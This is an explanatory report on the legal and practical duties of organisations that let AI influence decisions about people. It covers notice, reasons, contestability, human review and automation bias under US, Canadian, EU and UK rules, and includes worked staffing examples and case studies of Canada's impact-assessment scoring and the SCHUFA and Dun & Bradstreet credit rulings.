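# Accountability and support duties when AI systems affect citizens, caseworkers, inspectors, clinicians and legal processes

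## What people affected by an AI system are owed, and who does the work

Government agencies, hospitals, insurers and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, estimate risks, draft letters and recommend decisions. Some of these systems affect nobody outside the office, but others influence whether a family keeps its benefits, how much care an older person gets at home, or what happens to an asylum claim. An organisation that lets AI influence such decisions has a duty to tell the people affected that it does so, give them reasons, hear their objections, have a competent person review the decision, and keep records that an outsider can check. Lawyers usually treat these duties as questions of accountability, but they also require staff to answer the phone and reopen files.

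The duties depend less on the software than on how its output is used. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to give each household a *risk score*, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. Here the outcome is that the household has under-reported its income. If only the finance department uses the scores, adding them up to forecast next year's overpayments, no household has a decision to dispute, but the agency must still protect the personal data and should compare the forecast with the actual overpayments.

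That changes once a caseworker sees the score beside a family's file. The system is then used for *decision support*, meaning that it provides advice to a person who formally makes the decision. The caseworker needs to know what the score measures and how often it is wrong, and needs the authority to go against it. The agency needs an *audit trail*, meaning records that would let an outsider work out which data, system version and people produced the decision. The family also has a claim to know about the score. Under the Australian Government's *Contestability* guidance, agencies should notify people when AI has "materially influenced" an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and a recommendation to an official counts as material influence.

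Suppose the agency then removes the caseworker and lets the software decide to stop the family's payment and send the letter telling them. This is a *solely automated decision*, meaning no human takes a meaningful part in it, and the family may be short of food money within days. The letter has to give reasons specific enough for the family to answer. Someone has to hear that answer, preferably before the payment stops, and be able to continue or restore it. People will also call about these letters, so the agency needs *service support*, which means the continuing work of training, help lines, corrections, updates and fallback to human staff.

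Governments draw the line between these settings in different places. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) attaches duties to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effect, with or without human oversight, so a caseworker's signature does not exempt it. A score that only slightly influences the caseworker might still be exempt, though the Australian guidance would cover it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces minimum practices under both the Biden and the Trump administrations, so the American duties have outlasted a change of government.

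Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch the systems off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision. Still, the agency that would have to do the work is also the first to judge whether the duty applies.

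Four parties share that work. The *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, a definition the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces from the European Union's AI Act. A *professional user*, such as a caseworker, nurse or inspector, works with the output. The *affected person* bears the consequences and may never know that the system exists. An agency that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

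Most duties towards affected people fall on the deployer. *Article 26* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system runs. For listed uses, they must also inform people, even when the system only assists a decision. They must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only logs under their control, which could leave a gap where the vendor holds the records. These duties do not yet bind deployers of the listed systems. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the start for those systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

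### Where the duties come from

Much of the list is older than AI. Administrative law has long held that a public body should hear people before deciding against them. The leading American case on welfare is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which twenty New York City residents sued because officials had cut off their aid, or were about to, without a prior hearing. After the suits began, the city adopted a procedure in which a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient and a letter set out the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could include a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payment stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards. State rules required that hearing within ten working days, but counsel conceded in court that officials did not meet the limit.

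The majority found no fault with the letter and did not say that seven days was too short in itself. It found the procedure inadequate because recipients could not speak to the official who decided or question the witnesses against them. Many could not write well enough to argue on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them was poorly placed to present their side. The Court held that before aid stops, a recipient must have timely notice with detailed reasons and a chance to answer in person, with a lawyer if they can find one. The hearing need not resemble a trial, but the decision maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original determination, and should state the reasons and the evidence for the decision.

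New York argued that stopping payments before a hearing saved public funds, and that it also saved hearings, since most people accepted a termination without challenge. The Court accepted that prior hearings would cost more and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It still ruled against the state, because a person with no other income may lose the means to live while waiting for a hearing. In a footnote it quoted an observation that pursuing an appeal takes "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" that few dependent people have. If that is right, a low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are correct. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people its own officials believed ineligible, and that nothing in the Constitution required this.

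Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court turned this weighing into a general test with three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, apply the test to AI. They argue that an agency that has never measured how often its system errs cannot do this weighing. They also doubt that lawsuits can make up for the lack of measurement. When Michigan residents sued over an automated system that accused unemployment claimants of fraud, the federal court focused largely on the wording of notices and spent little time on how the agency had designed and supervised the system.

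Constitutional due process binds governments, so private insurers and hospitals answer mainly to other laws. Data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, whoever holds it. In Europe it also restricts solely automated decisions, though how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category is a separate legal question. Under professional liability law, a clinician or lawyer who acts on a wrong output still owes the patient or client ordinary professional care, even if the tool came from a vendor. Consumer law can require private firms to give reasons. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused loan applicant to the specific reasons, however the lender reached the decision.

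### Disputing a result and getting it changed

*Contestability* is the practical ability to dispute an output or decision as wrong and have someone re-examine it. *Recourse* is the ability to get a different result next time by changing one's own situation, when the decision is treated as correct. A family told to earn less or move house has recourse, but it needs contestability if the agency recorded the wrong income.

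*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out a sequence that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021. The system makes a decision, the person learns of it and of their ability to contest it, they receive an explanation, and a review then starts through some channel. The process fails if any step is missing. For example, an appeals panel doesn't help people whose letter never mentioned it. The article also puts the burden on the operator to prove that the decision was fair and lawful. Otherwise, a claimant would have to find the fault in software that only the agency and its vendor can inspect. As a practical counterpart, the Australian guidance advises agencies to have someone who can answer questions in a court or tribunal about what the system did, which that person could not do without an audit trail.

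The first review is usually an *internal review*, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it before any tribunal or court does. It counts as *human review* only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Replacing the system's result with another is an *override*. The AI Act's design rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, cover the power to disregard, override or reverse an output. They also cover the main threat to the use of that power, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

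Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes experiments in which tools that gave direct answers, rather than helping people deliberate, led users to rely on them more over time. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, those users missed even obvious errors. This suggests that reviewers may get worse at their job because the system is usually right. However, Spatola is a social psychologist summarising their own work in an opinion piece and gives no effect sizes, so the article does not show how large the effect is. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, evidence of real oversight goes beyond an organisational chart and includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalation.

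How many flags a reviewer should overturn depends on the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that really have the condition the system looks for. This can be low even when a system sounds accurate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 households, or 1,000, under-report their income. A model catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, which is 4,950. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 15%. A careful reviewer would overturn about 85% of the flags, and an override rate of 5% would be a sign that the review had failed. Michigan's fraud system did worse than this example. It accused nearly 40,000 people, and Ho and colleagues give its error rate as 93%, which means only about 7% of the accusations were correct.

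### Moving the work to the citizen

An organisation can avoid much of this work by leaving it to the affected person. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) provides the standard terms for the burdens people bear when they deal with the state: *learning costs* (finding out what a programme offers and whether they qualify), *compliance costs* (forms, documents, renewals) and *psychological costs* (stigma, stress, loss of autonomy). For someone whose payment an algorithm has stopped, these would mean working out what the letter is about, finding two years of payslips, and living under suspicion in the meantime.

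Burdens can serve legitimate ends, such as keeping ineligible people out. But how they are split between state and citizen is often a political choice that looks like a technical one. Moynihan and colleagues show that the burden in Wisconsin's Medicaid programme shifted with the philosophies of three successive governors. They also cite research showing that a small official effort can make a large difference: reminders from the US tax authority raised take-up of a tax credit by 41% among people who seemed eligible but had not claimed it.

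The transfer is easiest to see in help lines. In 2021 researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices, and fewer than 40% of those to state unemployment agencies reached a live person, according to Ho and colleagues. Claims during the pandemic had run at up to 33 times the normal volume, and one state that thought it needed at least triple the staff got only 42% more. None of the state unemployment agencies had a comprehensive system for checking whether callers got through or got correct answers. The US tax authority, by contrast, has tested its own phone line since 1988, and reported 91.4% accuracy on tax law questions in 2023. The OMB memorandum directs agencies to design appeals that place no unnecessary burden on the individual.

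### A worked example

In this invented example, an agency makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions a year. Staff review 10% of them at 20 minutes each, which takes 3,333 hours, or about two full-time employees at 1,650 working hours a year. People appeal 2% of the decisions, and each appeal takes five hours, which adds 10,000 hours, or about six employees. Appeals take three times as many hours as reviews, although there are only a fifth as many appeals.

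If only wronged people appeal, the 2% is the share of decisions leaving the office that are wrong (*e*) multiplied by the share of wronged people who appeal (*a*). For example, *e* could be 10% and *a* 20%. In general, the yearly workload in hours is 3,333 + 500,000 × *e* × *a*.

| Wrong decisions | Wronged people who appeal | Appeals | Total staff hours | Full-time staff | Wrong decisions nobody appeals |
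|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2,000 | 13,333 | 8 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 1,000 | 8,333 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 8,333 | 5 | 19,000 |
| 10% | 40% | 4,000 | 23,333 | 14 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 40% | 8,000 | 43,333 | 26 | 12,000 |

An agency that gets 5% of its decisions wrong can have the same workload as one that gets 20% wrong, if the worse agency makes appealing hard enough. Their staffing budgets would look the same, and New York's remark that most people accept a termination without challenge would be true of both. If an agency with a 10% error rate improves its letters and help line so that 40% of wronged people appeal instead of 20%, it needs six more staff, and its managers will have to explain the increase even though the agency has made no more mistakes.

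The table also leaves out the appellants' own time. If each of the 2,000 appellants in the first row spends eight hours on documents and phone queues, they spend 16,000 hours in total, more than the agency does.

Extra review saves staff time only if many wronged people would otherwise appeal. Checking another 10,000 decisions takes 3,333 hours. If one in ten is wrong and the reviewers catch every error, they correct 1,000 decisions. At a 20% appeal rate, only 200 of those would have been appealed, so the agency saves the 1,000 hours those appeals would have taken. It breaks even when two in three wronged people would appeal. Below that rate, the reason to do the review is to protect the people who would have lost the money without appealing, 800 of them in this example.

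## Canada: duties set by an impact score

Before a Canadian federal department launches an automated system, it must score the system's likely impact. The score determines how much explanation, outside review and human involvement the department must provide. This is the central rule of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is an administrative policy for federal departments, not an Act of Parliament. The directive took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020.

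The government ties duties to impact because administrative law entitles people to more procedural fairness when a decision is more significant. A tool that sorts files should not need the same scrutiny as one that decides who may enter the country. Europe's AI Act also scales its duties, but by risk class, whereas a Canadian department calculates a score from 106 answers about its own project.

### Decision support counts

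The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision, because it covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgement. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies at any point in the process that leads to a decision about a client. This includes fraud scores, summaries of a person's file, recommendations to approve, and chatbots that suggest a course of action to an officer.

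The Canadian test covers any system that contributed to the decision, so it is broader than the American "principal basis" test. This breadth matters because software can shape a decision before the official starts to think about it. For example, if a summary leaves out the document that proves an applicant's income, the officer may refuse the application in good faith.

A system also doesn't have to use AI to fall under the directive. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files into simplified views for immigration officers. The immigration department has defended it as a Microsoft Excel tool that makes no decisions. Neither point would exempt a new tool of this kind from the directive, but Chinook dates from 2018, and the rules apply to older systems only when a department significantly modifies them.

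The directive does not cover some software, such as spam filters, cost calculations from published formulas, and checks that an applicant is over 18 where the regulations plainly require it. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which is excluded by its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

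### From answers to a level

The impact score comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire. Its 65 risk questions carry different weights, and the points add up to a *raw impact score*. Another 41 questions about what the department is doing to address the risks produce a *mitigation score*.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
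|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department deducts 15% from the raw score only if the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points. It then divides the raw score, less any deduction, by 169 to get the final percentage. A result of 0% to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and 76% to 100% is Level IV (very high).

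The deduction can lower a system's level if its score is near a boundary. A system with 90 raw points is at 53%, or Level III, where a human must make the final decision. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it at Level II, where the software may decide alone. Some of the mitigation points come from measures that the directive requires anyway, such as a way for people to challenge decisions.

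Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about effects on people. A system with the worst possible answers on impact, and no points anywhere else, would score only 31%, which is Level II. Real systems with severe effects will nearly always score higher, for example because they use personal information, but the formula does not guarantee that they reach a high level.

Staff who do not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit, but on risk questions a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its system. As a safeguard, the Secretariat has departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, when they should know more. Departments must then publish the final results and update them on a schedule or whenever the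 system's functions or scope change.

### What each level requires

The table follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the directive's fourth review, except for the row on contingency planning, which comes from the 2023 directive. The government adopted amendments in June 2025, and the clause numbers in its current guidance do not match the proposal's, so the adopted text may differ in detail from the table.

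| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | At every level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in all service channels | As Level I | Also directs people to the published explanation | As Level III | Yes |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II | Published account only |
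| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts | No |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III | Power to override only |
| Training | How to use and explain the system | As Level I | Also technical aspects, and repeated | As Level III | Yes |
| Contingency planning | None | None | Recovery and continuity plans in case the system is unavailable | As Level III | No |
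| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board | Yes, by more senior people as impact rises |

At every impact level, departments must also consult their lawyers at the concept stage, test the data and model for bias before launch, monitor the outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive calls this last duty "recourse".

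At Level II and above, the individual explanation must give the principal factors behind the output, such as the weights in a score, and describe how officers used that output. A letter that says only that an applicant did not meet the criteria would not be enough.

### A published assessment, rescored

One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model for managing employment insurance work. The model is at Level I, with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. On the current form, 30 out of 169 is 18%, which is still Level I, and 29 mitigation points are far too few for a deduction. The published results list no requirement for peer review, notice, or Gender-based Analysis Plus (a study of how a system affects different groups of people). Under the 2024 proposal, the department would at least have to give notice.

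This model scores well below the 44 points at which Level II starts. Suppose a riskier version scored 42, with the department answering "little to no impact" when asked about people whom the model wrongly overlooks. If the department corrected that answer to "high impact" and the correction added two points, the system would reach 44 points, or 26%, and move to Level II.

The department would now have to get a review from an outside expert and publish it or a summary of it. It would also have to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus and give an individual explanation to each claimant it denies a benefit. It would not need a human to make the final decision, since that duty starts at Level III, about 43 points higher.

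Scores from different years are hard to compare. Another set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a tool that picks out the employment insurance claims where recalculation is most likely to change the benefit. The tool has only 27 raw points but is at Level II. If both forms used the same percentage bands, the maximum score must have been below 108 on this tool's form and above 115 on the workload model's. So a department's duties can depend partly on which version of the questionnaire it filled in.

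### Who checks the score

Each department scores its own system. At Level II and above, outside experts are supposed to check the result. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they begin by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They then look at the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and staff training, though they need not reproduce the system's outputs. The guide suggests one to three months for the review. At Level IV, the experts must write at least two independent reports.

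The department chooses these experts and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest, which the department itself must assess and manage. Departments may publish a summary instead of the full report, and the guide encourages but does not require them to publish their response.

A Level I score exempts a system from peer review, so no outside expert checks whether the score is too low. The same problem arises when American agencies classify their own AI uses. Publishing the answers behind the score offers some protection because outsiders can read them and object, but only if the answers are detailed enough to reveal errors.

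### Visa triage in practice

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the model identifies simple cases for faster processing, such as those of some applicants whom Canada has approved within the past ten years. It sorts the rest by complexity and sends them to officers. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that routine applicants get automatic approval on eligibility, and that an officer then assesses whether they are admissible and makes the final decision.

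The assessment puts this system at Level II. The department's main argument for a moderate rating is that the model can only help an applicant. When IRCC (2022) extended the system to all overseas applications, it said the software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

Das and colleagues compared the published assessment and its peer review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. The two documents disclose a fair amount about how IRCC governs the system. The assessment describes bias testing, audit trails and logs of overrides. The peer review, by the federal National Research Council, identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of explicit conditions. The reviewers suggested experimenting with more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

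An applicant would learn much less about their own case. The assessment gives little detail on which features the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects the outcome. It rates the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", again because the system only sorts and approves. Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a long written answer, and the assessment repeatedly notes that supporting documents are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whether the bias tests were any good.

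On Reddit, applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. One said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours because of insufficient finances, and asked whether the C$1,500 the friend had reported was really not enough. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or compared their waits with the official estimate. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that another refusal would harm their future chances.

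These Reddit posts are weak evidence about the model itself. Only about 5% of them, roughly 160, fell into the groups that the researchers linked to visitor visas, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample. Officers wrote the refusals, and the study does not compare applicants the model sorted with applicants it did not sort, so it cannot show that triage caused any delay or refusal. It does show that the documents left these applicants' practical questions unanswered, even though the reviewers had praised the model as transparent.

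The study also argues plausibly that the questionnaire gives too little weight to time. A refusal looks reversible because the applicant can apply again, but a visa needed for a wedding is of little use if it arrives afterwards. Faster processing for routine cases mostly helps people with the easiest applications. It may also help other applicants by freeing officers' time, which IRCC could test by comparing waiting times for each complexity group before and after the system was introduced.

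According to the assessment, IRCC does not show officers the model's rules or its analysis of an application. This should limit automation bias, since officers have no score to defer to, but it may also make decisions harder to explain. The 2024 proposal would have departments explain to a refused person how officers used the system's output. An officer who never saw the analysis cannot explain how it affected the case, so the department would have to reconstruct this from the records.

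Timing also weakened the scheme. IRCC started the triage in 2018 with applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. It published the algorithmic assessment on 21 January 2022, the date it gave Parliament in *Q-1772* (2023), and announced the extension to all overseas applicants three days later. The department may have broken no rule, because the pilot began before the directive. But the model had been sorting applications for more than three years without a published assessment, and critics had almost no time to object before the extension. The peer review was done in 2018, a year before the directive, and does not cover everything in it, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page.

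A department that started the same pilot today would have to publish its assessment first, because the requirement now applies to a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real people.

### What the reviews changed

The government amended the directive in April 2023, after its third review, and in June 2025, after its fourth. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) listed problems with the directive's scope, explanations, peer review and timing of publication. The 2021 text (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) required departments to complete the assessment before launch but set no such deadline for releasing it. The 2023 version required both before launch. The 2023 amendments also widened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing and data governance, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress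 on AI in government*. New questions in the questionnaire covered why a department wanted to automate and how the system would affect people with disabilities.

People consulted for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* wanted open data on whether departments complied with the directive. The review left the scoring method and the adequacy of safeguards for low-impact projects to later reviews.

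The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring notice at Level I so that people would know about every system in use. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. An override log would help a department notice reviewers who approve nearly everything. Routes of appeal would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access", which earlier versions of the directive had not required.

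Officials also proposed that departments no longer be allowed to replace peer review with an article in a scientific journal, because journal reviewers were unlikely to cover ethical as well as technical issues. They wanted to drop the duty to release source code, arguing that it applied to no other government software, and the duty to plan for outages, because security policy already covered it. Under the peer review guide, departments should still give reviewers their contingency plans at Levels III and IV.

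The questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions at the time of the proposal, and now has 65 and 41. Since the 2025 update, departments have also had more space to explain their answers. If they use it, their explanations could address part of the objection from Das and colleagues.

To check compliance, officials proposed that the assistant deputy minister responsible for a system send the Secretariat a summary before launch, explaining how the system's use is fair, effective and transparent. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. This would give someone outside the department a regular reason to look at Level I systems too. But the official who approves the assessment would also send the summary, and the proposal did not require the Secretariat to rescore the system.

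## Europe: credit scores and the right to an explanation

Canada's directive applies even when software only assists an official, but European data protection law has been narrower. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign the decision, or by buying a score from another company and calling it advice.

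Two women with poor credit assessments brought cases that partly closed off this route. Both cases reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts and leaves them to decide the disputes.

### When a score is a decision

The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. OQ asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner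 for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

That court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender might have to explain it to OQ, but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed the gap by interpreting "decision" broadly. Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that the result of a credit calculation can be a decision, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score's effects were significant enough. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision,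 and the agency must meet the duties that apply to such decisions.

Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring in principle, whether or not anyone objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In each case the person must at least be able to contest the decision, give their own view and get a human to intervene.

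The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law permitted the scoring. Its judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how firms use scores but not how agencies produce them.

### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began with a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. The agency explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had not explained enough. That ruling became final, but the City of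 Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done its duty.

CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

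The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because people cannot contest a decision effectively if they don't know what led to it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The agency could not excuse itself by saying that the calculation was complicated. It had to make clear which of her data it had used. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the operator had received a different assessment from the one CK saw, the agency had to explain the difference as well.

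Austrian law generally denied access to data when doing so would protect a trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance with a general rule. An agency that claims secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

### How much human involvement is enough

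One can infer a three-part test for meaningful human involvement from the two rulings, although neither defines the term. The parts are how often a bad score settles the outcome, whether the person deciding has other information and the authority to act on it, and whether the organisation can explain what that person contributed. Only the first part comes directly from the SCHUFA ruling. The other two follow from the purpose of the safeguards, because putting one's view to an employee achieves little if the employee cannot act on it.

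If 1,000 applicants score below a lender's cut-off and the staff refuse 990 of them, that is "almost all", so the score is very likely a decision in itself. This is much harder to argue if the staff look at payslips and approve 300. The Court gave no percentage. Careful staff may also have a high refusal rate, since the score may be accurate. Even then, the lender's score might still fall under Article 22, because the SCHUFA reasoning depends on what the score does to the applicant.

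It is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court relied partly on the fact that the agency knew the scoring method and the lender did not. That division does not exist when a benefits office calculates its own risk scores and shows them to its caseworkers.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is similar to the question in SCHUFA. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases.

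EU and UK law differ more in how they treat a decision once it counts as solely automated. EU law prohibits such decisions unless one of three exceptions applies, while UK law generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically without meeting an EU exception, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. Applicants in the UK rely more on the complaints process because there is no general prohibition to protect them.

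### Why a human reviewer may not help

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has examined what goes wrong when organisations rely on human oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses twelve mistaken assumptions.

| Assumption | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Real cases include situations that the design and training data did not cover |
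| It will pass unusual cases to a human | It may not detect them, or may have no way to hand them over |
| Automation does not affect human judgement | The output frames the options and encourages deference |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises | A reviewer who accepts outputs because a machine produced them adds nothing |
| The reviewer has authority to decide | Staff may fear the consequences of an override or feel unqualified |
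| Humans and machines do better together | The combination can keep the weaknesses of both |
| The reviewer has the means to override | Screens and controls may be unclear or slow |
| Explanations improve oversight | A plausible explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Reviewers miss subtle errors, and organisations may test less |
| Reviewers know what to do | Many receive no clear instructions or training |
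| Reviewers are able to do it | Few people can stay alert and take over at short notice |
| Reviewers want to protect those affected | Targets and loyalty to the employer may pull the other way |

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

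In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. In another experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, which matters for credit because the reviewer usually works for the lender.

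Some of the other examples, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, are less relevant because a loan officer has more time to react than a pilot, who may have only seconds. The list also can't show how often each problem occurs. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law, but many lenders who followed it would reach the same result as under the SCHUFA ruling.

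### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems even when a human makes the final decision. Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems, includes credit assessment. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for credit assessment and other uses.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Status for credit scoring, December 2026 |
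|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint capable overseers, monitor the system, keep logs, inform people | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Certain deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Original date, 2 August 2026, has passed; effect of the postponement open to argument |

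Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect and what harm it could do them. They must also set out who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. As in Canada, the organisation assesses its own project, but the European assessment produces no score that raises or lowers its other duties.

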